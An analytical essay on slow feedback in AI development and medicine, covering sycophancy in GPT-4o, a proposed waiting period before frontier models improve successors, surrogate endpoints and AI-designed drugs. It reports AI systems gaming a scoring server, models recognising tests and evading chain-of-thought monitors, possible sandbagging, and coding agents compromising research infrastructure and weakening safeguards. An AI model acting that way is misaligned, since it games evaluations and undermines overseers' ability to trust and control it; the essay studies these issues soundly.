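The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A change that raises w from zero to 25% leaves the candid answer ahead, so testing that change alone reveals no problem. A second change of the same size raises w to 50%, and the flattering answer wins.

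OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with everyone else's. Some of the experts who try out each version by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

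This episode only partly supports the argument from delay. The fault came to light three days after the rollout began, and some testers had partly noticed it earlier. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers. OpenAI needed to test for something other than user approval more than it needed extra time. However, this was an extreme case. A version that flattered people half as much might have pleased the same users without provoking enough complaints for OpenAI to withdraw it.

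Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some versions early, and promised to announce even small updates. It could do all of this within weeks, but it also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes much longer to measure.

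### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting human evaluators' quirks to make an answer look better without improving it. Suppose ChatGPT users ask about leaving their jobs and putting their savings into a restaurant. An enthusiastic answer gets a thumbs-up from 80% of them, and one that asks about rent and cash flow gets it from 60%. With a million ratings, a developer could measure that difference almost exactly within days. It would take a year or two to find out whether the restaurants survived and whether the users were glad of the advice, and ChatGPT has no button for reporting either.

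Ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can become a worse measure of helpfulness when a model is trained hard to raise them. Among the answers a model already gives, helpful ones tend to please users. Training then changes the answers to raise the rating further, and flattery may do this more easily than better advice, so the correlation between pleasing users and helping them may not hold for the new answers.

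Asking users again after six months would give a better measure, although users can be satisfied without having benefited. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so by the time the six-month results came in, the company would have replaced the surveyed version twice. It could use old conversations to learn which early signs predict later satisfaction, then train on those signs. That would save time as long as new versions pleased people in the same ways as the old ones.

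### Four weeks to study four weeks of use

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tried to measure the slower effects directly in a randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use such as difficulty cutting down.

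The revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. That doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

The study could have missed small effects. Each of the three modes had about 327 participants. In a simple comparison of two modes, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation and would often miss smaller ones. A smaller effect could still matter across 500 million users. Recruiting ten times as many people would solve this problem without lengthening the study.

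More participants would not reveal an effect that takes a year to develop. A year-long study would have outlasted several versions of GPT-4o. Even the four-week study's results described an earlier version of ChatGPT once OpenAI rolled out the flattering update, about five weeks after the paper first appeared.

### The wait that Amodei proposes

One response is to slow releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for companies developing the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also make further AI progress depend on progress in safety and impose a "speed limit" on AI that helps build AI.

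Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's passage on a speed limit. Amodei does not object to AI companies using models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, which they have long done, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, he suggests that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

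The stated purpose of the waiting period is to control speed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. Testing comes under other parts of the plan, so it would be unfair to judge the wait only by the faults it might reveal. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) explains that the reason for going slower is to give risk prevention time to keep up. Much of risk prevention consists of finding faults, so they are still relevant to judging the wait.

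Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, safety and security researchers may use the new model during those two weeks. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei says this delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. People and models found these issues by looking for them rather than waiting for consequences to appear.

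### What 60 or 90 days could reveal

When testers know what they are looking for, they may need only days. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a check of whether OpenAI's newest model would assist with biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. With the separate filters around the model switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. (With its normal safeguards on, the model had refused throughout.)

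Frequent faults with immediate results therefore don't require a 90-day wait. If a thousand copies each complete a thousand varied tasks in a day without a failure, the 3/N rule puts the failure rate on such tasks below about 3 in a million. The calendar matters for faults that depend on conditions which come and go, because there the trials are days:

| Length of wait | Share of days that could be bad despite a clean record | Chance of including a condition that occurs on one day a year | Last day to start a four-week study |
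|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19% | 4% | None |
| 60 days | 5% | 16% | Day 32 |
| 90 days | 3% | 25% | Day 62 |

Even 90 days without a problem are consistent with problems on about one day a month. Extending the wait from 14 days to 90 is an improvement because it leaves enough time to repeat the study by Fang, Liu and colleagues on each new model. But if a harm takes six months to appear, no trial is complete after 90 days, so the rule puts no upper limit on how often the harm occurs, however many people take part.

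The waiting period would provide the least evidence about the work it is meant to control. Developers couldn't watch the new model help improve its successors, because it would be barred from that work until day 91, when it would start with no track record in it. Staged exercises and real safety research, which Anthropic's version allows, resemble the barred work and would provide some evidence. Customers could provide more evidence about everyday faults, since the restriction in the quoted passage covers only research on future models, so companies could still sell the new one.

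Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the wait starts again when developers retrain a model to fix a fault. Restarting it after every correction would discourage companies from making corrections. But if the wait never restarted, a model retrained on day 80 could be released after at most ten days of observation.

### Tests that the model recognises

All these figures assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI published evidence against that assumption in November 2026, in the system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card reports that the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra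 already detected tests to a high degree, sometimes without writing that it had.

These findings don't show that Astra behaves worse outside tests, but they make its good behaviour in tests less informative. Suppose a model fails at rate q in real use, recognises a share s of its tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − s)q, so N clean trials show only that q is below about

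3 / (N(1 − s))

If the model recognises none of the tests, 30,000 trials without a failure put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 99% of them, the same result only puts the rate below 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on the failure rate, however many are run.

A longer wait increases N but does not change s. Testers also don't know s, because a model that recognises a test without writing that it has done so leaves no obvious trace. Retraining the model after each failed test might increase s, if the model learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests.

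Better test design can reduce s. Developers can build tests from recorded real work, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI did this when it simulated 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Developers can also monitor the model during real work, when there is no test to recognise. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose its value soon, if it hasn't already. Unlike a longer wait, these methods address the possibility that the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

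### Objections to the wait

Several critics think the wait is too short. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the idea and welcomes Anthropic's experiment as practice, but wants a longer period. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company's 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a precipice. Gould and Bostock argue that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

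Companies might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Lifland's estimates of the proposal's effect assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. An agency could instead measure the total improvement since the last model that completed a wait. But it would need to measure capability reliably, and a model might underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

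David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the whole plan. He called it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often through rules that only large companies can afford to follow (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wants product liability to discipline AI companies, with no system of government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

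The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Anthropic can afford mandatory audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, though according to Parekh the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would most restrict whichever company had just built the strongest model, and would give its rivals time to catch up. That makes it a poor way to protect a lead, though a leading company might accept it if the rest of the law helped it.

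One advantage of liability over a test period is that it covers harms nobody thought to test for. But lawsuits come after the harm, so liability has the same delay. If a chatbot's advice does damage over two years, the company may have replaced the model many times before the first judgment, and the victims would have to prove that the advice caused the damage. Compensation would come too late to help in a disaster on the scale that Amodei fears.

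Delay also has drawbacks, which Amodei accepts. Parekh reports his point that American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose its lead. A country that waited that long for several models in a row could lose much of its own lead, although research with older models would continue. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of commercial pressure. A law requiring the wait would remove the disadvantage among American companies but not against foreign rivals.

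The wait would also hurt people who need what better AI might provide. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. His proposal would let people use a new model for medical research from the first day, but it would delay later models and any treatments they might help find.

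## Medicines, where outcomes take months or years

However good AI becomes at finding treatments, someone still has to give them to patients and wait for the results. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Doctors have tried for decades to shorten the wait by measuring something quicker in place of the slow result, so medicine has unusually good records of when this works and when it leads to patients' deaths.

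### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is what researchers measure in a clinical trial to judge a treatment. The endpoints that matter to patients are how they feel, how well they function and how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a faster measurement, such as a blood test or scan, that researchers expect to predict one of these outcomes and use in its place. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* states that the agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of surrogate endpoints between 2010 and 2012.

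Blood pressure is one of the most reliable early substitutes for a slow outcome. A trial that waits for strokes needs many patients and a long time, whereas a doctor can measure blood pressure at any visit. Many trials, using different kinds of drug, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) prevents strokes, so the FDA accepts lower pressure as evidence of benefit. For hepatitis C, which damages the liver slowly, researchers check whether the virus is still absent 12 weeks after treatment ends.

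### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody had shown that this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did, using encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. The patients had few or no symptoms and at least six extra beats an hour.

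Each patient first tried the drugs openly while doctors recorded the heartbeat. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients went on to the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which.

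This design favored the surrogate, since everyone who got a drug had already responded well to treatment. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped it because of excess deaths too.

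Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting lesser harms would not have revealed the danger. (Waymo's use of serious injuries as a guide to deaths is better justified, because the same kinds of crash cause both.) An AI that prescribed heart drugs and learned from the heartbeat recordings would have received prompt, accurate feedback but still learned to choose drugs that killed people, and treating more patients would only have made it more confident in those choices.

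Doctors can also read too much into a bad result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they wrongly applied the trial's warning to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the researchers had not studied.

### How researchers validate a surrogate

Before the trial, doctors had evidence about patients but not about treatments. They knew that people with more extra beats died more often. FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a glossary entry, explains that such a correlation is necessary but not sufficient. Researchers also need to know that when a treatment changes the surrogate, the outcome changes with it. Let ΔS be a drug's effect on the surrogate and ΔY its effect on the outcome. In a simple model,

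ΔY = β ΔS + γ

where β is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and γ is whatever the drug does to the outcome by other routes. If extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, β is zero and suppressing them achieves nothing. Since deaths rose, the drugs probably also did harm by another route, which would make γ large.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must carry a treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that γ is zero. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains that this proved too strict because few treatments work by a single route. Researchers now usually collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial supplies one pair of values, ΔS and ΔY, and the surrogate is good if ΔS reliably predicts ΔY.

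Validation therefore needs slow results too, because each of those trials has to run until the real outcome appears. Only later drugs benefit from the shortcut. Validation can take years even when the trials are already done. An effort to have the FDA qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, although it required no new data. A new marker would need the trials as well. The Institute for Progress blames the delay on scattered data, weak incentives and an unpredictable process, all of which people could improve.

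A surrogate that works for one disease can fail for another. The time before a cancer gets worse predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. Many surrogates have little evidence to support them. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis across trials, and only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong links with patients' outcomes.

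Using AI to search for drugs makes this weakness worse. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate for health outcomes through trials of drugs that work in familiar ways. An AI that searches millions of molecules for the largest fall in blood pressure may find one that works in an unfamiliar way, with a γ that no earlier trial has measured.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has gone further in human trials than any other drug for which AI chose the target and generated the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with a median survival of three to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to rank proteins that a drug might act on and another to design molecules that block the top-ranked protein, TNIK. Getting from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company selects for the last studies before human trials, took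 about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). Insilico Medicine puts the usual time at 2.5 to 4 years.

Even this faster stage involved laboratory work. The first molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they dissolved poorly, so the team had to redesign them. The company says it typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project.

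The team also tested the target-finding system by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This test is quick and needs no patients, but it measures how well the system predicts the industry's choices, which often fail in human trials.

After safety trials in healthy people, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the drug in patients. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, they gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of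 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

That is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a difference between them of 119 ml, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +250 ml, which just includes no benefit. This was also the best result of the three schedules. The quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

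The decisive trial has just started. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks and again measure lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. Even if every patient had started that day, full results could not arrive before September 2027.

AI has not shortened this stage. Nerandomilast, a conventional drug for the same disease, also had a 52-week phase III trial, with 1,177 patients (AJMC, 2025). Lung function declines at the same speed whether or not AI designed the drug. Another 15 months passed between the publication of the 12-week results and the first phase III dose. By the company's figures, AI had saved 12 to 30 months early on, so this gap alone offset much of the gain.

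The delay also affects the AI that chose TNIK. The first strong evidence on whether it chose well will come at least three and a half years after Ren and colleagues published the choice, and even longer after the AI made it. Insilico Medicine selected 22 preclinical candidates between 2021 and 2024, so it may eventually learn from many results at once, but they will all be for candidates selected using old systems.

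The evidence from other AI-designed drugs is still inconclusive. Bilodeau reports that few have reached human trials. Those tested so far tend to do better than conventional drugs in phase I, which mainly tests safety, but this advantage may not last. A treatment for the nerve disease ALS that the company Verge Genomics identified using AI failed to get beyond an early trial.

### Can AI fit fifty years of biology into ten?

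In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepts that cells and animals limit how fast experiments can run, and that many experiments must be done in sequence. He still predicts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That period starts once there are millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

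Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks a large supply of talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because most of them don't depend on one another. He is very sceptical that biology could make a century's progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

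His case is strongest for the early stages. The search for rentosertib took between a third and two thirds of the usual time, with AI far weaker than he has in mind. The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, though. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have seen thousands of curiosities in bacteria without knowing which one would matter, and would have had to test many of them. AI could run those tests in parallel, but as Kelly argued, each would still take as long as the cells took to grow.

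On clinical trials, Amodei argues that much of the slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to

(σ / δ)²

where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is how much patients vary. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients, which makes recruitment faster. But each patient must still take the drug for long enough to show the effect. Amodei points out that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months. Those trials could finish quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus. Lung scarring offers no such help.

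He thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts where needed. One way to test the forecast is to count how many drugs can be developed one after another, each building on the results of the last. At 15 years per drug, 50 years is enough for about three. To fit three into ten years, each could take a little over three years. To fit three into five years, each could take about 20 months.

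Rentosertib's two patient trials total 64 weeks of treatment, or about 15 months. A three-year round looks possible for a disease like this if discovery, safety tests, recruitment and approval take less than two years in total. A 20-month round leaves only five months for those steps. The slower end of Amodei's forecast is demanding but compatible with the biology. The faster end needs better surrogates, or progress that depends less on each drug building on the last.

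His forecast for ageing is much harder to defend. He suggests that the human lifespan could double, and says the most important requirement may be reliable markers of ageing that stay accurate when people try to improve their readings. Such markers would let researchers judge a treatment in months, but validating one would require several trials that last until people become frail or die. The Institute for Progress thinks qualifying a truly new marker could take decades. Studies in short-lived animals could narrow the choice, and people might take a promising drug without proof, but nobody could know within ten years that the drug added fifty years to a human life.

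### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Doctors already know what the common acne creams do, so an AI that prescribes them only has to show that it chooses well. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot that Utah approved in October 2026. In the pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health can write a patient's first prescription for treatments applied to the skin.

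*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious failure would put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 would put it below about 0.6%. An AI that seriously failed one patient in 200 would still have an 8% chance of no serious failures in the first 500, and would then fail about 50 of the next 10,000. That risk may be tolerable for a skin cream, which patients can stop using if it irritates them, but the test would be far too weak for heart drugs.

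The stages also depend on the number of patients, not on how long ago they started treatment. Acne creams take weeks to work. If 500 people signed up in the first fortnight, the physician could move on to weekly samples before most of them knew whether their skin had improved. Until those results are known, the physician's opinion of each prescription is itself a surrogate. It should catch an obviously unsuitable cream, but a physician who sees only the information the AI saw may make the same mistake of diagnosing another skin disease as acne. Nolla Health could reduce this risk at little cost by having the physician also check each week on patients who started treatment two months earlier.

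## AI research as the task being automated

Most AI research experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for changes in patients, whereas a trial of a lung drug lasts a year because lungs deteriorate slowly. If feedback in AI research is fast, AI could quickly get better at building AI while remaining unproven as a doctor or a travel agent, and the improved AI might then find ways to speed up the slower fields. If feedback in AI research is also slow, the delay directly limits takeoff.

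### From an idea to the next model

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes research as a chain of steps in which a failure at any one can hold up the rest. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a core training run. Staff then use the new model in their own research, which closes the loop. These are rough current times for each stage:

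| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A person or an agent proposes a change and writes the code | Minutes to days |
| Small experiment | A small model trains with the change | Under two hours per run, days for a series |
| Large training run | A full-size model trains with many changes at once | Weeks to months |
| Evaluation | Automatic tests, then outside testers | Hours for the first, two or three weeks for the second |
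| Use by researchers | Staff work with the new model | Same day for obvious faults, months for some others |

The row for the length of the largest runs is the least certain, because companies seldom publish that figure. The interval between releases is easier to establish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. A full loop may take longer than that, because work on one model can begin before the previous one is released. It also may not include a full-size run from scratch, since a new version can build on the old one's training.

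In 75 days a team could run 900 two-hour experiments, each using the result of the last, but it might learn only once whether its ideas work together in a full-size model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one cycle of model development takes 20 days for ideas and code, 20 for small experiments, 60 for the large run and 20 for evaluation. Agents that made the first two stages ten times as fast would cut the cycle from 120 days to 84, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. But the company could instead still spend 40 days on those two stages and put far more tested ideas into the large run. Fast feedback on small experiments could make each new model a bigger advance without making new models much more frequent.

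### Feedback inside the company and outside it

The people who use a research agent work for the company that trains it. They usually see within hours whether its code runs, and a failed experiment normally wastes computing time without hurting anyone. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would have taken a person two or three days. It could work this fast because each test gave a result almost immediately.

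Large training runs can't produce results like that. They are also expensive, so companies are cautious about what they put into them. Epoch AI notes that when a risky idea fails, it costs a leading laboratory many times more than a smaller one, because the leading laboratory's training runs are many times larger. Most of the laboratories' spending on computing goes to experiments, some of which test whether a method still works as models grow.

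Tests on full-size models are necessary because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a method that needs a capable model may look worthless on a small one. Researchers can test several sizes and extrapolate, but their data won't show an ability that appears only at full size.

Other faults come to light in use. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The rest would still have reached users. In July 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions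 a later incident in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. This kind of fault can delay the discovery of others.

Research can continue on other models while work on one is paused. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing to other models. This supports the objection that a waiting period for one model would slow research less than its length suggests.

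### How much of the work agents can do

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

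Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks multiplies its success rate on a chain of tasks by more than two. If a project needs five such tasks, and each succeeds independently, the chance that an agent completes all five unaided rises from 0.06% at the March rate to 2% at the October rate, a 32-fold increase. A person would still have to step in on 98% of such projects.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Slow feedback probably doesn't explain the lower rate, because programmers can test much of that code in minutes. The rate may be low because serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

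The September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

Anthropic's evidence shows a similar division between carrying out research and choosing what to research. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

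In a more controlled test, each new model receives the code for training a small AI system and has to make it run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The score depends only on running time and the correctness checks, so this part of AI research is almost as well suited to rapid improvement as chess.

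Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, shown how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April.

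The improvement is real evidence, but 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions either, so the judge had to compare the actual outcome of the researchers' choice with a prediction of how Claude's would have turned out.

### Nine automated researchers and one score

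*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the clearest test of how much an evaluator that is cheap to run can help AI research. In it, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using the teacher's unreliable labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

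PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" stand for the two models' accuracy on test questions, and "ceiling" for the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that scored them. Their best method reached 0.97.

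The contest was uneven. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. The result is still impressive, and the researchers had expected several of the successful ideas to fail.

One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the strong model for its own prediction on each example, using several phrasings of the question. It then estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on examples of that kind, combines the two sources into a corrected label, and trains the student on the result. The method repeats the correction twice, each time using the newly trained student's better predictions.

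The nine agents running at once were copies of one model, so without different starting points they soon settled on a few similar ideas. They made much faster progress when each got its own direction, even a vague one such as reweighting the data. But a detailed workflow made them perform worse, because it kept them from running a small test of a doubtful idea before committing to it.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with a single answer changed and checking which version scored higher.

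Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. New patches led to new tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, says the team detected and disqualified these entries.

The team tested two of the legitimate methods on tasks the agents had not used in their search, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human result was about half as high. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

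The agents had made rapid progress in five days on a small model. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the failure is only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's opinion was too crude, and they tested only one idea.

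The experiment supports both sides of the argument about slow feedback. A quick score let agents do in days what might have taken people months. But the score measured success on one dataset with two small models, and only slower, more expensive tests could show where else the methods worked. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in safety research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

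### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expected results like the one on Sonnet 4. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI already helps build AI and that engineering is becoming automated. But he argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff, because friction wastes more of the effort as companies add agents and computing power. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

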